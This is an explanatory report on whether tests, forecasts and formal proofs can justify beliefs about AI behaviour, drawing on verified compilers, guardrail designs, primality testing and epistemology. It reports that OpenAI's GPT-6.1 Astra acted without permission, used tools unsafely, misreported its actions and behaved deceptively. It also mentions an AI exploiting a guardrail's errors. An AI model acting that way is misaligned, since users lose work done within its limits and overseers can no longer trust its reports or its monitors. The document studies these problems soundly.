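# Can probabilistic forecasts justify beliefs about how AI systems will behave, without formal guarantees?

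## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies that build AI systems, governments that regulate them and people who use them all act on beliefs about how those systems will behave. Engineers can prove mathematically that some programs meet their specifications. Nobody can yet prove the most important claims about a large language model in this way, such as the claim that it will not deceive its users or exceed its instructions. Beliefs about these claims rest on tests, track records, forecasts and argument, any of which can mislead. Whether they can still justify belief is a question partly for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, and partly for safety engineering, where people have long had to decide whether a machine is safe enough without being certain.

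In September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faced a decision of this kind about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that internal tests had found cases where the model continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or did not accurately report what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would hold the model back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

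OpenAI inferred from test results, without proof, that Astra would misbehave in users' hands. The inference was fairly easy because the tests had found the behaviour the company wanted to avoid. If the same tests had found nothing, OpenAI would have had clean results and perhaps a forecast of how often the model would overstep once millions of people were using it, but still no proof. It is much harder to say whether that would justify believing the model was safe.

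### Two claims about proof

Some researchers think that only proof is good enough for AI systems far more powerful than today's. A participant in the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion on a website for research into making AI systems act as people intend, pointed out that this view conflates two claims. The normative claim is that building powerful AI before having proof-level guarantees would be irresponsible, because extinction would be so bad and AI is a plausible enough cause of it. The empirical claim is that catastrophe is nearly inevitable if people run a powerful AI system without something like a proof that it will be beneficial.

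It is easy to confuse the two claims. The participant reported that some people who at first agreed with the empirical claim turned out, after further discussion, to hold only the normative one. The participant rejected the empirical claim and was undecided about the normative one, because powerful AI might also bring great benefits, including a lower risk of extinction from other causes.

A person can reject the empirical claim and still accept the normative one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an "extremely rough" guess of about 90% that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humanity, even if the people now concerned about the long-term future did nothing more. That leaves roughly a one in ten chance of extinction by that route. The guess was not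 specifically about AI systems that lack proofs, but someone who put the danger of unproven AI at the same level would have to reject the empirical claim, because a one in ten chance is far from inevitable. They might well accept the normative claim, because nobody would board an airliner with a one in ten chance of crashing, and extinction would kill everyone.

Some people still defend something close to the empirical claim. *The Problem*, an essay that urges government action, predicts that superintelligent AI built with anything like the field's current understanding and methods would lead to human extinction. This prediction is weaker than the empirical claim in one respect, since understanding and methods could improve a great deal without ever producing a proof.

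Some standards of evidence are stricter than ordinary testing but less strict than proof. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety claims should require more stringent evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. Navaie does not ask for certainty, and holds that no finite set of tests could give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose AI system, because the range of possible inputs and outputs is effectively unlimited. If that is right, and proofs are also unattainable, then the strict form of the normative claim forbids building powerful AI for now. Some people would welcome that consequence, but they would still need to argue that weaker evidence cannot reduce the risk enough, so even the normative claim depends partly on what tests and forecasts can show.

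### Belief, credence and justification

To believe a claim is to take it to be true. Philosophers distinguish this all-or-nothing attitude from confidence, which comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes a woman, Sophia, who believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria and is at least twice as confident of this as she is that tomorrow will be sunny there. A credence is a degree of confidence expressed as a number between 0 and 1, so someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. The encyclopedia's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the basic rule that if exactly one of several possibilities must hold, a person's credences in them should never be negative and should add up to 1.

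Philosophers disagree about how credence relates to belief. On one view, a person believes a claim when her credence in it passes some threshold. Rebus Community's *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* cites the philosopher Foley for this view.

Someone can hold a belief or a credence without being justified in it. As Titelbaum points out in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, saying that someone believes something describes how she takes the world to be, without attributing any particular level of justification to her. A belief is justified when its holder has good enough reason for it, whether or not it turns out true. For example, a driver who knows that competent engineers inspected a bridge last month is justified in believing it will hold, even if it fails. The same belief would be unjustified, though still usually true, if the driver held it because the bridge has a lucky number of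 girders. Navaie draws on a philosophical tradition that judges whether a belief is justified by whether the process behind it reliably leads from true premises to true conclusions. On that view, a forecaster's past record matters a good deal, especially their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

The engineers' reasoning about the bridge is non-demonstrative, which means that its premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. In a proof, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets a stated specification. A forecast is a probability or rate stated before the outcome is known. Developers often gather their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety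 Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides the evidence for such arguments into seven categories. One is formal methods, and the other six are empirical, comparative, risk-based, expert-derived, operational and mechanistic. Evidence in those six ordinarily leaves some room for the conclusion to be false.

### How far a test result should move a belief

A person's credence in a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. An older version of the encyclopedia entry on Bayesian epistemology in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rule that connects them: the posterior credence in a claim should equal the prior credence in that claim conditional on the evidence. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

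posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to a safety test of 520 prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a model. Suppose a developer fears that the model answers 1% of such prompts harmfully but hopes that the true rate is 0.5%. Not knowing which is right, the developer gives each a credence of 0.5. The model then gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts. The chance of this result would be 0.99^520, or about 0.005, if the rate were 1%, and about 0.074 if it were 0.5%. The result is therefore nearly fourteen times as likely at the lower rate, and the developer's credence in the higher rate should drop from 0.5 to about 0.07.

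Now suppose the harm is rarer. The developer fears a rate of 0.1%, hopes for 0.05%, runs the same number of prompts and gets the same perfect score. That score was likely at either rate, with a probability of 0.59 at the higher and 0.77 at the lower, so the credence in the higher rate falls only to about 0.44. If both rates were ten times smaller still, the credence would barely change, falling only to 0.49.

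The result also depends on the starting credence. A colleague who began with a credence of 0.9 in the 1% rate would still have a credence of about 0.4 after the first clean test. Both calculations are correct. They multiply different prior odds by the same factor, and more evidence of the same quality would bring the two credences closer together.

These calculations assume that the prompts behave roughly like independent trials. Kaur adds that the result applies to actual use only if the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive there, and if a good score reflects something more general than having learned to pass the test.

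### Chance and ignorance

A credence of 0.5 can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. If careful trials have shown that a coin is fair, someone about to toss it should have a credence of 0.5 in heads, and studying the coin further will not improve on that. This uncertainty is called aleatory because it belongs to the process itself.

Now suppose a bent coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, with no reason to favour either possibility. The credence in heads on the next toss is again 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. But much of the uncertainty is now epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance about the coin, which evidence can reduce. If the first toss lands heads, the credence that the coin favours heads rises to 0.9. The credence in heads on the next toss rises to 0.82, and then to 0.89 after a second head. Two heads from the fair coin would leave that credence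 at 0.5. Enough tosses of the bent coin would remove almost all the ignorance about it, and the remaining uncertainty would come from the chance in each toss.

The difference is irrelevant to a bet on a single toss but large over ten tosses. The fair coin has about one chance in a thousand of landing heads all ten times, while a person who does not know which way the bent coin leans should put the chance at about one in six.

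The same thing happens when many people use copies of one AI model. Suppose a thousand firms each give their copy the same dangerous task, and an assessor puts the risk of failure at 1% for each firm. If the failures are independent, we should expect about ten. If the 1% is instead the assessor's credence that the model has a hidden flaw that this task always triggers, there is a 99% chance that no copy fails and a 1% chance that all thousand do. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but a regulator would want to know which one the assessor meant.

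### Three kinds of claim

"This model is safe" can bundle together claims that need quite different evidence.

One kind of claim is about how often a known behaviour occurs, such as how often Astra proceeds without permission. The assessor knows what to count, so the main difficulties are running enough trials and making them sufficiently like real use.

Another is a claim about whether an unknown flaw exists. Navaie describes alignment research as a problem of evidence of absence, because researchers must justify the belief that no unacceptable failure will occur, and finding none is weak evidence unless the search was good. Kaur calculates that if a test procedure raises a false alarm only 1% of the time, one reproduced harmful output increases the odds that the model can produce such output about a hundredfold. But a clean result barely changes those odds when the harm is very rare.

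Improving a search for harmful behavior helps more than lengthening it. Kaur imagines a testing campaign with a 90% chance of drawing out harm if the model is unsafe and a 10% chance if its risk is acceptable. If the campaign finds no harm, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to reduce the odds as much, assuming a harm rate of 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for an acceptable one. The campaign's percentages are illustrative, and estimating the real ones is most of the work.

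Other claims are about systems that have not been built yet, so nobody can test them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, sort systems by the access an evaluator has to them. Some existing systems can be tested directly, while others are too complex, or their surroundings too varied, to test exhaustively. Systems that do not exist yet are either new designs of a familiar kind or unprecedented. Licensing authorities routinely approve unbuilt designs of the familiar kind, relying on predecessors, tested components and mature theory. For an unprecedented system, such as an AI far more capable than any person, nobody can check either the prediction or the argument behind it against experience. From the first of these categories to the last, the uncertainty shifts from mainly aleatory (due to chance)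 to mainly epistemic (due to lack of knowledge). Barrett and colleagues see a partial remedy in building and deploying gradually, which turns some predictions about a future system into claims about an existing one that people can at least partly test.

This report tests these claims against a series of cases. Formally verified software shows what a proof settles, and probable primes and lottery tickets show whether a high probability is enough for belief. The records of weather forecasters and AI forecasters help show when to trust a stated probability. Flight-control software and driverless cars show how far failure-free hours and millions of miles can support a claim about failure rates. Forecasts by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI test whether developers can predict a model's misbehaviour before release, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tests how informative an assessment is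 when the model can detect that it is being assessed. The remaining case concerns whether evidence from today's systems applies to more powerful ones.

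## Formally verified software: what a proof settles and what it leaves open

A proof can cover every possible run of a program, including those that tests miss. Researchers have still found faults in formally verified software, and knowing where those faults were helps separate the beliefs that a proof supports from those that need other evidence.

Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a program should do. The engineer also needs a mathematical model of how the program runs, which describes what each instruction does to the computer's memory. She then proves that every run the model allows satisfies the specification. These proofs are often too long for people to check reliably, so another program, a proof checker, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic.

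Suppose a program averages two positive whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum, and its specification requires the result to lie between the two inputs. We can prove this for every pair of numbers, because the sum is at least twice the smaller number and at most twice the larger. But computers often store whole numbers in a format whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. If both inputs are 1.5 billion, the sum does not fit, and on a typical machine it wraps round to a negative number, so the program returns a negative average. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that numbers can grow without limit, which is not true in this format.

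The specification is also weaker than it looks, because a program that always returned the smaller of the two numbers would satisfy it without computing their average.

### A verified compiler

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. If the compiler makes a mistake, a correct program can misbehave, and a proof about the source code no longer applies to what the machine executes. Xavier Leroy and his collaborators therefore built CompCert, a compiler for most of the programming language C, and proved that its translations are faithful. As Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, safety properties proved about the source code then also hold for the compiled program.

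*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) states the theorem about CompCert roughly as follows: if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program never does anything for which the C standard leaves the result undefined, then the output behaves as the source code prescribes. The output is assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions that other tools must still convert into a file the processor can run.

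In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. To ensure this, it had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of behaviour for which the C standard allows more than one option. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared their outputs. When one compiler's output differed from the majority, they had probably found a bug.

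Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing.

Csmith also initially exposed six errors that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All six were in the unverified front end, the stage that first reads the source code. Two more test programs showed that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce invalid instructions, though in practice the next tool in the chain rejected them. Testing also revealed a handful of crashes.

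Testing with Csmith found no errors in the middle stage of CompCert, which rearranges code to make it faster. All the other compilers tested had bugs in that stage. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find errors that produced incorrect code, despite about six years of processor time spent looking for them.

Those six years are fairly strong evidence in their own right, because the same search had found this kind of bug everywhere else. A tester with no access to the proof would have good reason to trust the middle of CompCert. But Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractional numbers), so its clean result is little evidence of how CompCert handles it. The proof covers basic floating-point operations, provided the program keeps the standard rounding mode.

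Monniaux and Boulmé later reviewed the known problems in CompCert and two modified versions of it, and also found none in the verified parts. Most were in the final stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. In one case, a faulty check in the code that copies blocks of memory made CompCert produce wrong instructions on four kinds of processor, without any warning.

Developers can respond to such faults by extending the proof. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the nuclear engineering company Framatome uses CompCert for software that shuts down reactors. CompCert's memory copying was slow and unproven, so Berard and Kreckel redesigned it in a version of the compiler and proved that the new expansion step preserves the program's behaviour. Engineers still have to validate the finished reactor software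 comprehensively, however good the compiler is.

### Three verified distributed systems

Compilers are an unusually favourable case for formal verification, because they read a file, write a file and stop. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together over a network, for example by keeping copies of the same data so that the service keeps running if one computer fails. In such a system, messages can get lost or arrive twice, and machines can crash halfway through writing to disk.

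*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found by reading and testing the code, in three systems that came with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Eleven affected the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications.

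Most of the shim-layer bugs came from assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could prevent users of the receiving server from ever seeing an update. One of Verdi's bugs was in code generated from a verified source. When a server tried to update a copy that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the server ran out of a type of working memory that the proof did not account for.

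One fault in IronFleet's tools was more alarming because it could make the proof worthless. If the theorem prover crashed, the build tool misread the resulting message and reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false.

The researchers also changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. They counted this as a specification bug. IronFleet's developers disagreed, because they had not understood the property they were proving to include that protection. No proof could have settled this disagreement, because it was about what users should be able to expect.

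Yet Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study, looked specifically for errors in the protocols (the rules by which the computers reach agreement), and found none. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and a year of bug reports from four comparable unverified systems contained 12 protocol errors. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users, but their evidence suggests that the proofs eliminated a kind of error that experienced programmers keep making.

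### Can anyone prove what a machine will do?

Philosophers and computer scientists argued about these limits long before anyone built CompCert. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust theorems because of a social process in which colleagues read a proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use it in their own work, which usually exposes mistakes. They concluded that proofs about programs could not earn the same trust, because such proofs are long and dull and hardly anyone would read them.

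Proof checkers weaken this argument. Nobody has to read every line of the CompCert proof if a trustworthy program has checked it. CompCert's checker, Coq, can itself be wrong, and Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that people have found about one critical bug in it per year. They think it very unlikely that someone would accidentally trigger such a bug and prove something false about a compiler without noticing. Many projects also rely on Coq, so it gets scrutiny that individual proofs do not.

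Something like the social process also continues alongside the proof. Yang and colleagues, who were outsiders, tested CompCert with their own tool, and CompCert's main developer responded partly by verifying some of the code where they had found errors. This scrutiny was most useful for the parts that no checker could cover.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more fundamental objection in 1988. He argued that a proof concerns abstract objects such as algorithms and idealised machines. Only observation can show whether a physical computer behaves like the idealised one, so we can never be certain that it does. Fetzer was right. With CompCert's missing size limit and Verdi's exhausted memory, the real system departed from the model, and a processor with a manufacturing defect would do the same.

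A proof is still valuable because it narrows the places where a mistake could break the proven property, from any line of the program to the specification, the model, the checking tools and the unverified surroundings. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can violate such a property only if the developers make an error in the program and also a matching error in the specification or the tools, which hides the first.

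Suppose there is a 10% chance that a program contains an error and, if it does, a 5% chance that a flaw in the specification or tools conceals it. The chance that the program has an error that survives verification is then 0.5%. The 5% could be far too low if both mistakes had a common source, such as an engineer who misunderstood what the users wanted and wrote that misunderstanding into both the program and the specification. Framatome guards against a related problem in its tools, one of which generates C code from engineers' diagrams while another checks the result. Berard and Kreckel explain that the two must share no source code, since a common fault could make the first tool introduce an error and the second miss it.

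A formal guarantee therefore supports a very high credence that the program meets its specification in the model. The belief that the model matches the real machine needs other evidence. Engineers can test the shim layer, and processor designers test their chips against the manuals they publish. The resulting belief about the real machine is not proven, but it can be much better justified than one based on testing alone.

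### "Guaranteed safe" AI

Some researchers want comparable guarantees for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that testing cannot provide enough assurance about systems that could cause great harm. It notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. It also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s, before engineers had a deeper theory, collapsed within a decade. The failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade.

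Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

A world model is necessary because the harm usually happens outside the computer. CompCert's proof only has to relate one text file to another, but if a specification forbids an AI system to take actions that injure people, somebody has to describe which actions lead to injuries. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is hard and that harm itself is difficult to define formally. The model they require can be incomplete, but it must cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution.

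A formal guarantee can be probabilistic. It might be a proof that the system always obeys the specification, but Dalrymple and colleagues also allow an upper bound on the probability that the system will break the specification, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes more accurate with more computing power.

Fetzer's objection is more serious when a proof relies on a world model. Suppose a developer proves that, under the model, the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a million, and is 99% confident that the model is accurate enough for the proof to apply. If it isn't, the proof gives no protection, so on this evidence the overall chance of catastrophe could be as high as about 1%, almost all of it from the possibility that the model is inaccurate. Tightening the proven bound to one in a billion would barely change that figure, whereas a better world model would lower it.

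### Bounding the risk under an unknown theory

One response is to consider many world models at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that assesses each action before an AI system takes it. The paper uses the analogy of a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions could understate the danger if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Adopting the most pessimistic prediction would be safe, but then one wildly implausible theory could block almost any action.

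Their method weighs pessimism against plausibility. Each theory has a posterior based on the data so far. For a proposed action, the guardrail finds the "cautious" theory, the one with the largest value of

posterior of the theory × probability of harm according to the theory

and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. If the bound exceeds some threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

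Imagine a system that controls a chemical plant and is considering whether to open a valve into a tank it cannot see. The figures here are invented:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank is empty | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| The tank is half full | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| The tank is full | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The half-full theory has the largest product, so the bound is 0.20. If the tank is full, the true probability of harm is 0.90 and the bound is far too low. If further readings raise the posterior of the full-tank theory from 0.05 to 0.06, while the half-full theory stays at 0.25, the full-tank product rises to 0.054. That is now the largest product, so the bound rises to 0.90.

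Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough data will always correct the bound in this way. As data accumulate, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable. If another theory still has the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, its probability of harm must be at least as large as the true theory's, because its posterior is no larger. The bound therefore cannot be too low.

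These results depend heavily on their assumptions. The true theory must be among those the system considers, with a prior above zero. If it is missing, the posterior may settle on the closest available theory, which could be right about nearly everything but wrong about the one action that causes a disaster. The simplest version of the result also requires independent observations from a source that does not change. This describes an AI agent poorly, because its own actions alter what it sees next. Another result from the same researchers covers data of that kind, but its bound holds only with some probability, and requiring a higher probability generally makes the bound looser.

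The simple result shows that some amount of data is enough, but not how much. An operator could not tell from the theorem alone whether the plant's guardrail had enough data. More specific assumptions about the theories can yield a rate, but somebody would have to justify those assumptions too.

Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists further problems. The guardrail may be far too cautious. If the tank is empty, a bound of 0.20 is twenty times the true risk. Exact calculation is feasible only in toy examples, so a practical version would use a neural network to estimate the probabilities. The AI system proposing the actions might then learn to exploit the network's errors. Bengio hopes that more computing power would make the estimates more accurate, so that safety could improve as AI systems become more capable.

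### How strong would the guarantee have to be?

Critics doubt that a weak guarantee would be worth having. If a machine makes DNA to order, a proof that it produces a dangerous pathogen in at most 1% of cases would not be reassuring, because one pathogen could be enough to cause a disaster and a malicious customer would keep trying. Even a bound of one in a million per order would allow an average of up to a thousand pathogens in a billion orders. The critics add that proving even a modest bound might require nearly as detailed a model of the machine, its users and the outside world as proving that the machine is almost certainly safe.

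Supporters reply that this misdescribes the proposal, which includes probabilistic bounds and several kinds of verifier. They add that a demanding goal is useful even if nobody fully reaches it, because it lets researchers say how far a method falls short. That is a fair defence of the research programme, but it does not change the critics' arithmetic. Against an adversary, or over billions of actions, both the bound and the chance that the world model is wrong have to be extremely small.

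How far the approach can go also depends on the task. A world model for one valve in a chemical plant might be good enough, since engineers know the relevant physics and can restrict what the controller does. But a general-purpose language model acts through conversation, code and other people's computers. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that formal methods depend on people being able to specify the important properties and verify them against a model or an implementation. Dykstra argues that people have to characterise a machine-learning system's behaviour statistically, because they cannot trace it through the code. Bengio and colleagues regard it as an open question whether anyone can carry out the guaranteed-safe programme.

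Proofs about the ordinary software around an AI system are more realistic. Researchers have verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and a similar proof could establish that an AI agent cannot write to files without permission, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. It would not establish that the agent uses its permissions as its users intend, or that it truthfully reports what it does with them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes failed to report honestly, and nobody has defined honesty precisely enough to prove that the next model will be honest.

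## Probable primes and lottery tickets: whether a high probability is enough for belief

People can choose between a proof that a number is prime and a high probability that it is, a choice they don't yet have about whether a language model is honest. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Mathematicians can prove whether any given number is prime, but programs that create encryption keys need primes hundreds of digits long, and they usually find them with a faster test that has a small chance of being wrong. Because mathematicians know how small that chance is, the test is a good case for asking whether a high probability is enough for belief.

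### A test with a known chance of error

The computer scientists Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed the test between 1976 and 1980. Each round puts the number being tested through a calculation that every prime passes, using a random smaller number called the base. A number that fails even one round is certainly composite, meaning it is a product of smaller numbers.

Suppose we want to know whether 91 is prime, and the random base is 2. Since 91 − 1 = 2 × 45, we raise 2 to the 45th power, divide the result by 91 and keep the remainder. If 91 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 90. To see why, square the 45th power, which gives the 90th. Fermat showed that if p is prime and does not divide the base, the base raised to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. So the 90th power would leave 1. And when p is prime, a number whose square leaves 1 must itself leave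 either 1 or p − 1. The actual remainder is 57, so 91 is composite. (It is 7 × 13, though the calculation does not reveal this.)

Some numbers need more steps. We write n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd, then divide the base raised to the power d by n and take the remainder. We square the remainder up to s − 1 times, dividing by n and taking the new remainder each time. The number n passes the round if the first remainder is 1 or if any remainder is n − 1.

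Composite numbers sometimes pass the test. For example, 91 passes with base 10 because the remainder is 90, and it passes with 18 of the 90 possible bases. Rabin proved that any odd composite number passes with at most a quarter of the possible bases. If we pick each base independently at random, a composite number therefore passes k rounds with probability at most 4^-k, which is about one in a thousand for five rounds and one in a million for ten.

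This bound applies to the chance that a composite number passes. The chance that a number is composite once it has passed also depends on the prior, and primes are rare among large numbers. If we pick an odd number of 1,024 binary digits (just over 300 ordinary digits) at random, the odds are about 354 to 1 that it is composite. Five passes multiply those odds by at most 1/1,024, which leaves them at up to 0.35 to 1. The chance that the number is composite could therefore still be as high as about 26%, although someone who ignored the prior might think it was below 0.1%. After ten passes, the chance is at most about 0.03%.

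The prior probability that a number is prime depends on what else we know about it. Easwaran (2009) points out in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* that even learning the last digit would change this probability. A number greater than 5 that ends in 5 is divisible by 5, so no test is necessary.

The true error is usually far smaller than these figures suggest, because composite numbers that pass with close to a quarter of the bases are very unusual. In 1993 Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance proved bounds for numbers picked at random. One of these bounds implies that if a random odd number of 1,024 binary digits passes a single round, the chance that it is composite is less than one in a trillion. But this applies only if the number was picked at random. A stranger who supplies a number may have searched for a composite that passes unusually often, so in that case we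 can rely only on the worst-case bound.

### Why mathematicians still want a proof

Mathematicians use probable primes for encryption, but they do not accept that a probabilistic test establishes that a number is prime. Fallis (2002) explains in *What Do Mathematicians Want?* that a number can join the list of the largest known primes only with a deductive proof. He quotes the computer scientist David Harel as saying that very probable answers are good enough for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival" but apparently not for mathematical truth.

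Fallis had argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason for this policy, meaning one to do with finding truth and avoiding error. A year later, in *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Fallis was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, should publish results confirmed in this way.

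He looks for a standard that ordinary proofs meet and the primality test does not. Ordinary proofs don't meet the standard of certainty, because mathematicians make mistakes. They took eleven years to find the error in Alfred Kempe's "proof" that four colours are enough for any map. Reliability doesn't favour proofs either, because the random test can be less likely than a proof to end in a false conclusion. We can prove that a number is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root, but a large number needs a vast number of divisions, and a person or computer could make a mistake in any of them. The random test needs far fewer calculations, and we can make the chance of unlucky bases as small as we like.

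Easwaran accepts all this and proposes a different standard, which he calls transferability. A proof is transferable if a suitable expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Unlike an ordinary proof, a probabilistic primality test doesn't meet this standard, because readers can check the calculations but must take the author's word that the bases were random.

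The composite number 91 shows why it matters that the bases are chosen at random. Suppose an author claims to have tested it with ten random bases: 9, 10, 12, 16, 17, 22, 29, 38, 53 and 62. It passes with all ten, as any reader can confirm. If the bases had been random, a composite number would have had less than one chance in a million of passing. But the author picked them from the 18 bases that make 91 look prime, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal this.

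If everyone agreed on a fixed list of bases instead, an author could choose a composite number that passes the test for every base on the list. In 1995 François Arnault published a 397-digit composite number that the mathematics program Maple reported as prime, because Maple always used the bases 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11.

A sceptical reader can repeat the test with her own random bases. Easwaran replies that she would then have new evidence, but the author's argument would still not have transferred to her. He compares this with the natural sciences, where readers trust that an experiment happened as described but can often reproduce it. Jackson disagrees in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* (2009), arguing that randomized arguments do transfer on any suitable definition. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis acknowledges that Easwaran found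 a gap in his earlier work, which had considered only the goals of individual mathematicians.

On Easwaran's argument, the person who picked the bases is still justified in believing that the number is prime, because they know that the bases were random and so have excellent evidence. The argument raises a problem for everyone else, but the problem is serious only when they cannot easily run the test again.

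### When a laboratory reports its own tests

Outsiders are often in that position with AI. Suppose a laboratory publishes transcripts of ten thousand tasks in which its model never deletes a user's files without permission. A regulator can read every transcript and confirm that the model behaved well, but she can't tell from them how the laboratory chose the tasks, or whether it ran others that it left out.

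Selective reporting can make weak evidence look strong. If a flawed model has a one in four chance of passing each of twenty independent sets of tests, it will pass five on average. If it passes five and the laboratory publishes only those results, a reader who thinks no other tests were run will calculate that a flawed model had about a one in a thousand chance of passing them all.

The laboratory could also mislead itself and others without hiding anything. If engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes a well-known set of tests, they may end up with something like Arnault's number, which passes the chosen tests but lacks the property they were meant to detect. An outside assessor can guard against this by writing and running new tests herself, if the laboratory gives her access to the model.

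Even then, she lacks a guarantee like the one behind the Miller-Rabin test. Rabin proved that, for any odd composite number, at least three-quarters of the bases will show that it is composite. Nobody has shown that a dangerous model must misbehave on any particular share of tasks, and even ten thousand clean transcripts are weak evidence against a very rare failure.

Easwaran makes a similar contrast within mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked an enormous number of cases without finding an exception, and most mathematicians believe the conjecture. But nobody knows how likely so many successes would be if it were false, so we cannot calculate how much they should raise our credence. Most tests of AI systems are more like this search for exceptions than like a test for primes.

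### Lotteries and prefaces

Suppose the assessor overcomes all these difficulties and reaches a well-founded credence of 0.999 that the model is safe. In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg described a problem for the view that anyone with so high a credence in a claim should believe it.

A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If any credence above 0.99 is enough for belief, it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 1,000. If it is also rational to combine these beliefs, we should believe that every ticket will lose, even though we know that one will win.

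Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because a larger lottery brings it back. We have to give up at least one of three ideas: that a high probability is enough for belief, that we may always combine rational beliefs, or that it is never rational to believe a contradiction. Kyburg gave up the second idea.

In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) found a similar problem in ordinary life. A writer believes every statement in her long book. But readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. Each of these beliefs looks rational, but they cannot all be true.

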